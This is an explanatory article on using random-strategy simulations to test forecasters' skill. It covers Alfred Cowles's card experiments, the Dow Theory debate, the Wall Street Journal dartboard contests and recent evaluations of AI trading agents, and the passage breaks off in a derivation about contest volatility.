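# Random-strategy simulations as a test of forecasting skill

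## What does it mean to compare a forecaster with random strategies?

A random-strategy simulation is a statistical test of a forecaster's skill. The tester simulates many forecasters who choose at random under the same conditions as the real one, then counts how many do at least as well. If hardly any do, luck is a poor explanation of the real results, but if a third do, the results give little reason to believe that the forecaster has any skill. Economists tried the idea on stock market forecasters in the 1930s, and researchers now apply it to fund managers, venture capitalists and AI trading programs. Weather and earthquake forecasters use similar tests.

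The comparison starts with a track record, which is the complete, dated list of a forecaster's calls and their outcomes. If a tipster makes forty calls and later shows only the best fifteen, no test can correct for the missing ones. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a rule for US brokerage firms, bars them from citing past profitable recommendations unless they list, or offer to supply, every recommendation of the same type from at least the preceding year, with dates and prices. The dates also guard against look-ahead bias, which occurs when someone reconstructs past calls using information that wasn't available at the time.

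Skill is the part of a record that comes from information or judgement and that one would therefore expect to recur. The record alone does not show how much of it is skill. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, for example, is nearly always right but takes little skill. Meteorologists therefore define skill in relative terms. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which studies how to check weather forecasts, defines it as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one such as random chance. This comparison is needed because a forecaster may look accurate only when the weather is easy to predict. The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*, from the US weather service, similarly defines skill as performance relative to some standard. A claim of skill must therefore name its standard, or baseline.

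### The procedure

1. Fix the record and the score. The tester decides which calls count, when to read off each outcome, and which number sums them up, such as the share of calls that were right or the average return. This has to come first, since a tester who tries several scores and keeps the most flattering one has already spoiled the test.
2. State what a forecaster without skill would do. This means writing rules for a random strategy, a simulated forecaster that makes its choices by chance. It might buy on the same dates as the real forecaster and hold for as long, but draw the stocks from a hat. Giving it the same dates, choices and limits, so that only the tested decision differs, is called matching.
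3. Run the random strategy many times. Each run gives one score. The whole set of simulated strategies is the random baseline, and the spread of their scores approximates the null distribution, the spread of results to expect if the forecaster had no skill.
4. Find the real score's place in that spread, by counting the share of simulated scores that are at least as good.

The share in the last step estimates a p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the model is the forecaster with no skill from step 2, and the summary is the score from step 1. A p-value estimated by counting simulations is called a Monte Carlo p-value, and it needs a small correction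 because the number of runs is finite.

### Fourteen right out of twenty

Take a forecaster who names twenty stocks over some period and says of each one that it will rise. Fourteen do.

The obvious baseline is a fair coin. Twenty flips have 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes, of which 60,460, or 5.8%, contain at least fourteen heads. Out of 10,000 simulated coin-flippers, about 580 would do at least as well as the forecaster. This is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence of skill. One more correct call would have lowered the figure to 2.1%, so with only twenty calls it would be unwise to rely on any exact threshold.

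Now suppose that 60% of the stocks on the forecaster's list rose over the period, and that the forecaster predicted a rise every time. Someone who picked twenty stocks at random from the list and predicted a rise for each would get twelve right on average, and fourteen or more about 25% of the time. This higher baseline makes the forecaster's record of fourteen out of twenty ordinary rather than mildly interesting.

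The random draw is the better baseline here because this forecaster never predicted a fall, while a coin toss would predict one about half the time. If the forecaster had predicted ten rises and ten falls, a random strategy with the same mix would be right on about six of the rise predictions and four of the fall predictions, for a total of ten, which is also the coin's average.

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily buy and sell calls by three AI language models on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies. On dates when the market had recently fallen, Claude's calls were right 62.8% of the time and Gemini's 64.0%. Coin flips would almost never do so well over several hundred separate calls. But nearly all of these calls were buys, and 61.9% of all stock-days in those conditions led to a rise. The two models' accuracy rose and fell with the market. In calmer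 markets, where 53.2% of stock-days led to a rise, they were right only 48.1% and 49.7% of the time, so always buying would have been right more often.

### When a formula is enough

Both percentages in the example come from one formula. If $q$ is the chance that a single random call is right, the chance of at least fourteen right out of twenty is

$$\sum_{k=14}^{20} \binom{20}{k} q^k (1-q)^{20-k}.$$

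The formula gives 5.8% for $q = 0.5$ and 25% for $q = 0.6$, so no simulation is necessary. It assumes that every call is either right or wrong, that each has the same chance of being right, and that calls are independent.

Overlapping calls break the assumption that outcomes are independent. Suppose the forecaster's twenty calls cover only ten stocks, each called on a Monday and again on the Tuesday, for a month ahead both times. The two outcomes for a stock will nearly always agree, so the record is effectively ten bets, each counted twice. Fourteen right out of twenty then amounts to seven right out of ten, and coin flips would get at least seven right about 17% of the time.

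Shared dates cause a similar problem, because stocks picked on the same day tend to rise or fall together with the market. A simulation can deal with this by keeping the forecaster's dates. One policy in Zhang's ledger often sold, and in 58.5% of 53 exits the stock fell over roughly the next month. To judge this figure, Zhang replaced each exit with a randomly drawn stock on the same date, scored the whole set, and did this 5,000 times. The random exits preceded a fall 51.4% of the time on average, and 16% of the random sets did at least as well as the real one. For the policy's purchases, the simulation also replaced each real stock with a single random one throughout, so that all trades in a stock still moved together and the simulated portfolio was as concentrated as the real one.

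The other common reason to simulate is that payoffs are unequal. In venture capital, where investors buy stakes in young companies, a few investments grow enormously and many come to nothing, so counting right and wrong calls misses most of what matters. The average of a handful of such outcomes doesn't follow a standard distribution either. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) dealt with this by building random portfolios from real deals. They scored each deal by the size of the company's next funding round divided by the size of the current one, or zero if no new round came within three years. Then they replaced every deal in an investor's portfolio with a random deal from the same year, industry and region, averaged the scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. The random portfolios include rare huge successes about as often as chance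 would produce them, so there is no need to assume a distribution.

The real portfolios were very similar to the random ones. Slightly fewer real portfolios ended near zero, but very high multiples were no more common than under random choice. The score is only a proxy, because the data show how much money companies raised, not what investors earned.

### What a high place shows

The 5.8% is a p-value, so it describes how compatible the data are with the hypothesis that the forecaster was merely lucky. It is not the probability that this hypothesis is true, which Wasserstein and Lazar list among the things a p-value does not measure.

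Suppose that 50 of 1,000 forecasters have real skill and are right on 70% of their calls, while the other 950 are right half the time. Each makes twenty calls. About 30 of the skilled forecasters will get fourteen or more right, and so will about 55 of the unskilled ones. Nearly two thirds of these 85 people have no skill, although the p-value for fourteen right is 5.8%. If 500 of the 1,000 were skilled, fewer than one in ten of the people with such records would be unskilled. The probability that a good record is due to luck depends on how common skill is, which the simulation does not measure.

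A small p-value means that the record fits poorly with the random strategy as the tester defined it. The forecaster may have skill, but the rules of the random strategy may also have been wrong, as with the coin in a rising market, or someone may have singled out the record for being good, which inflates it (the selection effect). A large p-value is also weak evidence against skill, at least when the record is short. If the tester requires fifteen correct calls out of twenty as evidence of skill against the coin, a forecaster whose calls truly have a 60% chance of being right will pass only about one time in eight. This chance of detecting real skill is the test's power.

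### Indexes, peer groups and fixed rules

Most investors compare a fund with a market index, other funds, or a simple rule, and each of these comparisons can mislead. They never see how the fund compares with random strategies.

An index such as the S&P 500 is the usual benchmark for stocks. A portfolio's excess return is its return minus the benchmark's. The comparison is easy to understand, and an investor could have bought the index instead. But the index gives only one return for each period, which doesn't show how far an unskilled investor's return might differ from it. Burns Statistics' *Random Portfolios* (2009), a summary of a conference talk, says that a fund must be compared with its benchmark over many years before the test has reasonable power, and that a benchmark is easier to beat in some years than in others. An article in Family Wealth Report says the test takes decades.

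A portfolio can also beat an index for reasons unrelated to skill in picking stocks. The S&P 500 is cap-weighted, meaning it holds each company in proportion to its market value, so the largest companies dominate. An equal-weighted portfolio holds the same amount of every stock and therefore leans toward smaller companies. A lean toward a type of stock whose returns move together is called a factor exposure. In *Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing*, Bachelard, Chalkis and colleagues (2024) simulated a manager who picks S&P 500 companies by how often the letter Z appears in their names. From 2000 to 2022 the Z portfolio beat the index by 6.2% a year. Portfolios for every other letter also beat it, by varying margins, as did portfolios that excluded only the companies with a given letter. Most of the letter portfolios leaned toward small and cheap companies,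 and most fell well inside the range of portfolios drawn at random from the same stocks.

The same problem occurs with AI traders. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), the stocks that the agents bought beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500 by 1.01% over the next twenty trading days, and the stocks they sold beat it by 0.94%. The list of stocks was a good one to draw from over that period, so the purchases alone make the agents look successful. The bias can reverse in other periods. According to *Malkiel's monkeys* (2026), random portfolios beat the cap-weighted market in 96 of 100 trials over 1964–2012 but have done poorly in recent years.

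A peer group consists of other forecasters or funds of a similar kind. It gives a spread of results, but its members may be doing different jobs. When critics compared the University of California's pension fund with funds such as CalPERS, a paper for the University of California Academic Senate (2009) objected that a fund's return depends mainly on its mix of asset classes, so raw comparisons between funds with different mixes give no information about how well the funds are managed. Peer groups also lose members that fail. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues found that, in US mutual fund data, counting only the survivors raised the average return by 0.07% a year in one-year samples and by 1% a year in samples longer than fifteen years. Even without these problems, a ranking of peers would partly reflect luck. One remedy is to simulate the peers. An article from the CFA Institute, an association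 of investment professionals, credits Ron Surz with pioneering simulated peer groups, which are made up of realistic portfolios that one could build from an index's members and are a form of random baseline.

A fixed simple rule does the obvious thing. Weather services compare their forecasts with persistence (conditions will stay as they are) and climatology (the long-run average). In investing, the rule might be "buy everything and hold". A forecaster who beats such a rule has added something to it, but not necessarily judgement about individual cases.

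Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Policy-Value Audit*, separated the effect of buying more often from skill at choosing when to buy. They let an AI agent override a fixed trading rule ahead of 723 company earnings announcements. The agent changed the rule's decision 310 times, mostly from holding nothing to buying, and beat the rule by 15.2 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per announcement. They then kept the number and type of changes the same but assigned them at random among the announcements where the agent could have made them. These random versions beat the rule by 25.8 basis points on average, since stocks in this set tended to rise after earnings. The agent had gained by buying more often, and its choice of when to buy was, if anything, slightly worse than chance. It was correct in 155 of its 310 overrides (50%), against 52.1% for the random versions. The uncertainty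 is wide, and the test could have missed a moderate amount of skill.

They also measured how often each test finds skill where there is none. They simulated thousands of agents with no skill at choosing announcements and ran each test at a level that should wrongly find skill about 5% of the time. Testing whether the gain over the fixed rule was above zero found skill in 11.6% of the agents, while comparing them with the matched random baseline found it in 5.3%. More data makes the first test worse, because agents can gain over the fixed rule without skill, and a larger sample makes that gain easier to detect.

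The result of a comparison with random strategies depends on the rules the tester chooses for generating them. Random portfolios can be centred on the equal-weighted or the cap-weighted market, with weights spread narrowly or widely, and these choices can change the result for the same fund. Bachelard and colleagues reject random portfolios as a significance test of investment performance and use them only to describe the range of results. The objection is strongest for whole funds, because the manager chooses the weights and there is no agreement on what a manager without skill would do. It is weaker for a list of dated calls, where the tester can hold nearly everything fixed and randomize only the choice of stock. Even then, the result depends on the pool from which the random strategy draws, so a published p-value is incomplete without a description of that pool.

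## What did the first random baselines show about stock market forecasters?

Alfred Cowles used playing cards to build one of the first random baselines for stock market forecasters. He ran an investment advice service in Colorado Springs and had been collecting other people's forecasts since 1927. According to Kapuria-Foreman's *The Cowles Commission*, a history of the research institute Cowles founded in 1932, forecasts after the 1929 crash were so poor that he closed the service and set out to learn what moves the market. He presented his results, *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, to a meeting of economists and statisticians in Cincinnati on 31 December 1932 and published them in the first volume of *Econometrica* (Cowles 1933).

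### Twenty-four forecasters and a pack of cards

The paper covered 45 agencies, which attempted two different things. Twenty fire insurance companies and 16 financial services tried to pick stocks that would do better than the rest. Another 25 financial publications tried to predict the market as a whole. (The groups add up to 61, so some agencies must appear more than once.)

The stock pickers did slightly worse than the average common stock. Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* gives Cowles's figures. The 16 services made some 7,500 recommendations between January 1928 and July 1932, which trailed the average by 1.43% a year. The insurers' purchases from 1928 to 1931 trailed it by 1.20% a year. Cowles also tested the best individual records in both groups and found no clear sign of skill.

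Cowles made up random portfolios and random market forecasts with cards to see what luck alone would produce. He did this more than a decade before physicists at Los Alamos made the "Monte Carlo" method famous in their work on the hydrogen bomb (Edwards 2013, *Eighty-one years later*). Cowles's new step was to compare a forecaster with chance, since simulation itself was already in use. *Stochastic Simulation in the Nineteenth Century* (Stigler 1991) reproduces three papers from 1876 to 1890 that used generated random numbers to study statistical procedures.

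To test publications that forecast the market, Cowles shuffled cards and drew one at random, according to the historian Walter Friedman, quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Goofy Origins and Dismal Track Record of Modern Economic Forecasting*. This gave him 24 imaginary records to compare with 24 real ones. According to passages reprinted on the blog The Irrelevant Investor, the imaginary records represented "random action at random intervals", so chance decided both what each forecast was and when it changed.

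As a group, the real publications did 4% a year worse than the average random record. The most successful of them did no better than the best random records, and the heaviest losses among them tended to be larger than the heaviest random losses. Cowles concluded that the best forecasters were little, if at all, better than chance and that the worst might be worse than chance.

The first half of that conclusion rests on a fair comparison, because Cowles compared the best of 24 real records with the best of 24 random ones, and picking the best inflates both. The second half is less secure, because he made only one set of 24 random records, and the extremes of so small a set vary a lot by chance. If the forecasters had been no different from the cards, the worst of the 48 records would have been a real one half the time, and the four worst would all have been real about one time in 18. The forecasters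 also read the same news and often agreed, so several could easily have gone wrong together.

The publications' optimism is a simpler explanation for the heavy losses. In 1931 the market fell 54%, and the publications made sixteen bullish forecasts for every three bearish ones. Random forecasts with the same proportion of bullish calls would also have lost heavily that year. A forecaster can therefore do worse than a random baseline by being habitually optimistic, even without a tendency to pick the wrong moment.

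Cowles also tried a more conventional test, for which he needed to know how many of a publication's forecasts were independent rather than repeats of the last one. Kapuria-Foreman recounts that he assumed an average number of revisions a year and calculated correlation coefficients for the best two and worst two forecasters. He worried that four forecasters were too few to establish the whole distribution. The best two did slightly better than chance and the worst two did much worse, which agrees with the results from the cards.

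### The half-invested baseline

*Stock Market Forecasting* (Cowles, 1944) extended the short original record of four and a half years. It followed 11 of the original 24 publications, seven through July 1943 and the other four until 1938 or 1939. Novel Investor reports that more than half of the original 24 had shut down by then. If mostly bad forecasters shut down, the 11 would look better than the full list.

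The first problem was to turn prose into numbers. The wording was often vague enough for a forecaster to argue afterwards that a reader had misunderstood it. Cowles had two readers grade each forecast separately for how bullish or bearish it was, and averaged the two grades. The average determined how much of an imaginary investor's money would be in stocks:

- 100% bullish: all of it
- 50% bullish: three quarters
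- doubtful: half
- 50% bearish: a quarter
- 100% bearish: none

If one reader rated a forecast 100% bullish and the other rated it 50% bullish, the investor would hold 87.5% in stocks. If a publication skipped a week, its latest forecast still applied. Compounding the weekly results gave the investment's final value.

Cowles used no cards this time. He compared each forecaster with what he called the "random forecasting record", which was simply the result of keeping half the money in stocks in every period. Let $m_t$ be the market's change in week $t$, as a fraction, and $q_t$ the share of the money that the forecaster would have put in stocks. His index of performance after $n$ weeks is

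$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{1 + q_t m_t}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} m_t} - 1.$$

A positive index means the forecaster did better than the half-invested record. Cowles illustrated the calculation with a hypothetical forecaster and a market that goes from 50 to 60, 75, 75, 60 and 54 over five weeks. The figures below omit his rounding.

| Week | Market change | Half-invested record | Forecaster's share in stocks | Forecaster's record | Index of performance |
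|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20% | 1.100 | 100% | 1.200 | +9.1% |
| 2 | +25% | 1.238 | 0% | 1.200 | −3.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 1.238 | 50% | 1.200 | −3.0% |
| 4 | −20% | 1.114 | 100% | 0.960 | −13.8% |
| 5 | −10% | 1.058 | 50% | 0.912 | −13.8% |

The forecaster takes a lead over the baseline in the first week by being fully invested in a rising market, then loses it by staying out of the market in the second. The third week changes nothing because the market does not move. In the fourth, the forecaster loses heavily by being fully invested. In the fifth, the forecaster and the baseline are both half invested, so the index stays the same even though both lose money.

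The half-invested record gives the average random result without a simulation. Suppose someone tosses a coin each week to decide between all stocks and no stocks. The market moves in four of the five weeks, so there are 16 equally likely combinations, and their average final value is 1.058, the same as the half-invested record. This holds for any number of weeks, as long as each week's toss is independent of the others.

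But the formula Cowles used in 1944 gives only the average, whereas his cards in 1932 had given him a rough spread of results. The 16 results run from 0.72 to 1.50, and 11 of them are at least as good as the forecaster's 0.912. Nearly a third of these coin-tossers would therefore have done worse than the forecaster, even with its index of −13.8%.

### What the eleven forecasters did

On average, the 11 forecasters beat the half-invested record by 0.2% a year. Six did better than it and five did worse. The best was ahead by 6.02% a year and the worst was behind by 5.62%.

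The forecasts were as lopsided as before. Of the 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were bullish, 1,107 doubtful and 1,085 bearish, and all 11 forecasters made far more bullish calls than bearish ones. Yet bear markets took up 98 of the 186 months, and the market finished at about two thirds of its starting level. When Cowles divided the period into 17 major swings, he found that the consensus was right in every bull market and wrong in every bear market, the same result as someone who was always optimistic.

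If each bullish forecast counts as fully invested and each bearish one as fully out, the average position was about 76% in stocks, compared with 50% for the baseline. The index of performance therefore reflects both how bullish forecasters usually were and whether they changed their opinion at the right time. Because the market fell over these years, an investor who held a constant 76% in stocks would have trailed the half-invested baseline. Over a rising period, the same investor would usually have beaten it.

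Cowles suspected that forecasters were optimistic for commercial reasons, since readers prefer good news and a gloomy forecaster may not stay in business. In their defense, he also noted that past prices gave them reason to expect a recovery. From 1871 to 1927, industrial stocks gained an average of 3.8% a year before dividends and never went more than 9.75 years without reaching a new high.

Cowles warned against taking the best record, +6.02%, at face value. It was the best of 11, and someone with no ability might well produce one impressive result in 11 attempts, which is known as the selection effect. He added that the worst forecaster was wrong by almost as much as the best was right, as one would expect if luck had scattered the records around zero.

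Cowles did not estimate how well the luckiest of 11 random forecasters would do. Suppose the market's annual returns had a standard deviation of 25%, which seems reasonable for a period that includes the crash. If coin-tossers moved between all stocks and no stocks for 15.5 years, their annual returns would have a standard deviation of roughly 3.2 percentage points around the half-invested record. At least one of 11 independent coin-tossers would beat that record by 6.02 points or more a year about 28% of the time. If the random forecasters instead made bullish, doubtful and bearish calls in the same proportions as the real ones, their positions would vary less, and the chance would fall to about 6%. Luck could have produced the best record, but this is less certain than Cowles's discussion suggests.

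### The forty-year record

For a better check, Cowles took the agency with the best record, which had been publishing since 1903, and extended that record back to cover 40 years. Three people, whom he did not name, had made the forecasts in turn, each a follower of the last. Cowles treated their work as one record.

He also allowed for dividends, brokerage charges and interest on idle cash, and changed the comparison from a half-invested record to a continuous investment in the stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Following the forecasts would have returned 14.2% a year, against 10.9% for the Dow. Capital gains, before dividends and interest, were about 13% a year in the first decade, 7% in the second, 13% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Following the forecasts would have made no profit from 1909 to 1915 or from 1937 to 1943, but stock prices also fell over both periods.

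The years before 1928 are the most informative part of this record because Cowles did not use them to choose the agency. The 3.3-point advantage over the Dow is weaker evidence because it also includes the years for which he singled out the agency as the best of 11. Cowles thought capital-gains tax might remove most of the advantage, but he judged that the agency's success was "not entirely accidental".

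Part of his reason was that the method seemed to have a basis in how prices move. The forecasters believed that trends tend to continue, so they waited for the market to turn and then followed it. Cowles and a colleague, Herbert Jones, had tested this idea in 1937 by counting how often a rise followed a rise or a fall followed a fall. Monthly stock prices from 1836 to 1935 showed 748 such continuations and 450 reversals. Tossing a penny would give about 599 of each, with a standard deviation of 17.3, so the number of continuations was more than eight standard deviations above chance.

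The penny was the wrong baseline for this test. Dimand and Veloce (2010), in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, note that Cowles himself and the statistician Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that the result came partly from averaging prices. Suppose that each month's figure is the average of that month's prices, and that the market jumps in the middle of February. The average rises by half the jump in February and by the other half in March, so one jump looks like two successive rises. Even if daily prices moved at random, monthly averages would continue in the same direction about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a penny. The observed share was 62%. If the whole series consisted of such averages, averaging would account for about two thirds of the apparent tendency to continue.

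The artifact weakens Cowles's explanation for the 40-year record but not the record itself, which came from actual forecasts and a market index. Dimand and Veloce also point out that later writers cited the 1937 paper as evidence that stock prices are random, although it reported the opposite.

### William Peter Hamilton and the problem of risk

In the 1933 paper, Cowles also evaluated one forecaster by name, William Peter Hamilton, who edited the Wall Street Journal and was the leading practitioner of the Dow Theory, which tries to recognise the market's main trend from the movements of stock averages. Cowles extracted 90 predictions of a change in the market from Hamilton's editorials, of which 45 were right and 45 wrong. According to Novel Investor, an investor who followed Hamilton from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12% a year, while the Dow returned 15.5%. From these results, it seemed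 clear that Hamilton had no skill.

Robert Rhea, who also promoted the Dow Theory, objected in the same year. Dimand and Veloce describe his objection as similar to one that economists made 65 years later, that Cowles had compared the two returns without adjusting for risk. Hamilton's followers were sometimes out of the market, and at those times they missed some of its gains but also avoided its losses.

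How badly Hamilton's followers did depends on how much of the market's risk they took. If cash earned 5% a year, an investor who kept two thirds of the money in stocks and one third in cash throughout would have earned about 12%, the same as someone who followed Hamilton. In that case, if Hamilton's calls kept his followers less than two thirds exposed to the market on average, they beat a passive investor with the same exposure, and if the calls kept them more exposed than that, they did worse. The 12% and 15.5% returns don't show which happened, because neither measures the followers' average exposure.

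Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, reexamined Hamilton's editorials and reached the opposite conclusion from Cowles. They found that Hamilton's calls from 1902 to 1929 produced positive risk-adjusted returns, with a high Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe asset, divided by its volatility) and a positive alpha (the part of a return that exposure to the market does not explain). In their view, Cowles's own evidence supported the Dow Theory as Hamilton applied it.

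A forecaster who is right 45 times and wrong 45 times can still do well by being out of the market during the largest falls. The count doesn't reflect this because it gives equal weight to a small rise and a crash.

Comparing a cautious forecaster with a fully invested index makes caution look like a lack of skill when the market rises. The bias reverses in a falling market, and anyone who held cash between 1929 and 1932 would have beaten the Dow without any forecasting skill. Matching the random strategy to the forecaster's time in the market removes much of this bias, because the two take roughly the same risk on average. Cowles's half-invested record uses 50% exposure for everyone, so it is a fair match only for forecasters whose average position is close to that. His comparison for the 40-year record was probably unfair to the agency, since its followers earned more than the Dow while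 sometimes keeping part of their money out of stocks.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether the method would have kept working after Hamilton. They trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to imitate his market calls, and ran it on later data. LeCompte, summarising the results for the research site CXO Advisory, reports that trading costs rule out large excess returns after 1929. The strategy did continue to reduce volatility, a benefit that again would not show up in a comparison of returns alone.

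## What did the contests between professionals and darts prove?

In October 1988 the Wall Street Journal started the Investment Dartboard, a public contest between professional investors and chance. It was based on the economist Burton Malkiel's claim in *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* (1973) that a blindfolded monkey throwing darts at the financial pages could do as well as the experts, on the theory that prices already reflect all available information. Four professionals each chose a stock, and four other people, starting with Malkiel, each threw a dart at stock tables on an office wall. The paper then compared the price changes of both groups' stocks with the Dow Jones Industrial Average.

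A contest lasted one month at first and six months from 1990, with a new one starting every month. The paper retired the feature in 2002, and The Wall Street Journal's *Journal's Dartboard Retires After 14 Years of Stock Picks* (2002) gives the tally for the 142 six-month contests completed by then, with five still running:

| | Average six-month gain | Contests the professionals won against it |
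|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.2% | |
| Darts | 3.5% | 87 of 142 |
| Dow | 5.6% | 76 of 142 |

If each contest had been an independent coin toss, the professionals would have beaten the darts 87 times or more only about 0.5% of the time, and the Dow 76 times or more about 23% of the time. The contests overlapped, so both figures are probably somewhat too low. Still, luck alone is a poor explanation for the lead over the darts, and most of the later argument was about whether something other than skill could have produced it.

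### The jump on publication day

The contest measured each stock from its closing price on the day before publication. If readers bought a stock because a professional had recommended it in the Journal, the resulting rise counted toward the professional's score.

Liang, Ramchander and Sharma (1995), in *The Performance of Stocks*, studied 120 professional picks and 120 dart picks from October 1988 to June 1991. They measured abnormal returns, the difference between a stock's actual return and the return predicted from its past relation to the market. The professionals' picks had an abnormal return of 2.87% on publication day and 0.80% the next day. The dart stocks appeared in the same column and hardly moved, so readers were evidently reacting to the recommendation. Barber and Loeffler (1993), in *The “Dartboard” Column*, found a two-day abnormal return of 4% and twice the normal trading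 volume.

The publication-day jump was larger for picks by professionals with a winning record. The Journal invited the two best performers in each contest to play again, alongside two newcomers. For contests announced in 1990 and 1991, Allen and Awang-Damit (1998), in *The Wall Street Journal Investment Dartboard*, found a jump of 3.28% for 37 picks by returning winners and 2.60% for 53 picks by newcomers.

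The effect on the tally depends on whether the jump lasted. If the professionals kept a two-day gain of 3.7 points for the full six months, removing it would cut their average from 10.2% to about 6.5%. They would still be three points ahead of the darts, but less than one point ahead of the Dow. If the jump faded within weeks, it did not raise their six-month score. The Journal lengthened the contest partly for this reason.

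Most of the studies found that the jump faded. Barber and Loeffler saw a partial reversal within 25 trading days and attributed the jump to both naive buying and real information. Allen and Awang-Damit found that the gains of both groups had almost vanished after 20 trading days. Bing Liang, who was not part of the 1995 team, reported in *Price Pressure* (1999) that the jump reversed within fifteen days and that investors who followed the experts lost a risk-adjusted 3.8% over six months. The loss was larger in the 1995 study, where the professionals' picks had an abnormal return of −9.22% after six months, compared with +0.12% for the darts.

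Losses of this size are hard to reconcile with the professionals' healthy average in the contest. The periods differ, but the way Liang and colleagues calculated the expected return may also explain part of the gap. They estimated how each stock normally behaved from 250 trading days that ended about six months before publication. Suppose that a stock beat the market by 0.07 percentage points a day in that window. Its expected return after publication then includes the same daily gain, so if it merely keeps pace with the market, it appears to lose about 9% in six months. Professionals who favor stocks with a good recent run would look bad on this measure even if their picks did no worse than the market.

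Albert and Smaby (1996), in *Market response to analyst recommendations in the "dartboard" column*, tested how much this choice matters by estimating normal behaviour from a period after publication instead. They found a similar jump but no significant reversal, which is consistent with the picks containing real information, although they could not rule out price pressure from readers. Their method could understate the reversal, because it would treat a slow decline after publication as the stock's normal behaviour. The size of the six-month reversal is therefore uncertain.

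### Riskier stocks and missing dividends

Malkiel also objected that the professionals chose riskier stocks, which rise faster when the market is rising, as it was for most of the 14 years. Allen and Awang-Damit cite Barber and Loeffler's finding that the professionals' picks had faster earnings growth, much lower dividend yields and slightly higher betas than the dart stocks. Beta measures how strongly a stock moves with the market, so a stock with a beta of 1.2 tends to rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. Ferraro and Stanley's *The investment value of analysts' recommendations* (2000) found that the professionals had both the highest average return and the highest standard deviation in the contests of 1990 to 1996, and concluded that they did not significantly outperform.

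Beta can explain only part of the professionals' 6.7-point lead over the darts. The Dow gained 5.6% in an average contest, so even if the professionals' stocks had a beta 0.5 higher than the darts' stocks, which is more than a slight difference, that would have added less than three points to their return.

The contest also counted only price changes, which favours companies that pay small dividends. Dickens and Shelor (2003), in *Pros win! Pros win!… or do they?*, examined this along with risk. They first found that the professionals' price gains were higher than their market risk would predict, but they distrusted the models behind that result and turned to a test called second-order stochastic dominance. Let $F_A(t)$ be the share of A's returns that are at or below $t$. A dominates B if

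$$\int_{-\infty}^{x} F_A(t)\,dt \;\le\; \int_{-\infty}^{x} F_B(t)\,dt \quad \text{for every } x,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one $x$. Each integral is the average amount by which returns fall short of a target $x$, counting returns above the target as zero shortfall. Whatever target an investor sets, A falls short by no more than B on average. Anyone who prefers more money to less and dislikes risk would then choose A, or at least not prefer B.

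On price gains alone, the professionals dominated the darts but not any market index. When Dickens and Shelor added dividends, they found no difference between the professionals and the darts, which they say supports an earlier paper by Metcalf and Malkiel (1994).

This is weaker evidence against the professionals than it first appears. A gap of 6.7 points in six months is far larger than any plausible difference in dividends, which usually amount to a few percent a year. But dominance must hold at every target, so a small change among the worst results can break it even if the gap between the averages stays large. Dividends probably narrowed the professionals' lead without removing it.

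### A weak opponent

Atkins and Sundali (1997), in *Portfolio managers versus the darts*, found that the professionals beat the darts by a wide margin, but their lead over five market indexes was not statistically significant. The darts trailed the Dow by 2.1 points per contest, which accounts for nearly a third of the professionals' lead over the darts. The dartboard included many small companies, while the Dow holds thirty large ones, and random picks beat such an index in some periods but not in others.

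Three years earlier, the same two researchers had concluded in *Expertise in investment analysis* (1994) that the experts beat both the darts and market averages, but that no class of expert consistently beat the others. Ferraro and Stanley found that some individuals had excellent scores, but these tended to be people who had taken part only a few times. Luck would produce the same pattern, because an average over one or two picks varies much more than an average over ten.

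### One draw per contest

Malkiel complained that "four darts were not what I recommended", because he had advised buying a broad cross-section of stocks. Four darts are also a poor random baseline, because they produce one random portfolio rather than a distribution of them.

Results varied widely between contests. According to The Irish Times' *Throw a dart, make a profit*, the darts gained 36.4% from January to June 2001, while the professionals lost 3.7%. In the contest that ended in March 2002, the professionals gained 38% and the darts lost 17.8%. The nine contests that ended from July 2001 to March 2002 lowered the darts' average since 1990 from 4.2% to 3.5%.

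A single contest provides almost no evidence of skill. Suppose that a single stock's six-month return has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points around the market's return. If the stocks vary independently, the return on a portfolio of four has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the difference between two such portfolios has a standard deviation of about 28 points. Professionals with no skill would then beat the darts in half of all contests, and would win by 20 points or more in about a quarter of all contests.

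If the 142 contests were independent, averaging over them would reduce the standard deviation of the gap to about 2.4 points, well below the professionals' average lead of 6.7. Much of the remaining noise came from the darts' own luck. The Journal could have removed it by simulating a thousand dart portfolios each month and comparing the professionals with the average of those portfolios. This would have halved the variance, the same reduction as running the contest for twice as long. It would also have shown how unusual the professionals' result was each month, not just whether they beat one dart portfolio.

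### Why a contest rewards volatile picks

The contest's rules gave the professionals a reason to pick stocks differently from how they would invest clients' money. Winning brought publicity and an invitation to return, while finishing last was about as bad as finishing third.

Milevsky and Salisbury (2004), in *Probabilistic Investing*, worked out how to play a similar contest in Canada's Globe and Mail, where each contestant picks one stock for a year and the best-performing stock wins. One of the two researchers had won it in both 2002 and 2003. They looked only at volatility and ignored differences in expected return, which are almost impossible to estimate over such a short period.

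Take three contestants whose picks have the same expected return and move independently. Two of the stocks are equally volatile and the third is $s$ times as volatile. The third contestant wins by beating both opponents at once. The two margins share the third stock's return, so they have a correlation of $s^2/(1+s^2)$, and for normally distributed returns the chance that both are positive is

$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\right).$$

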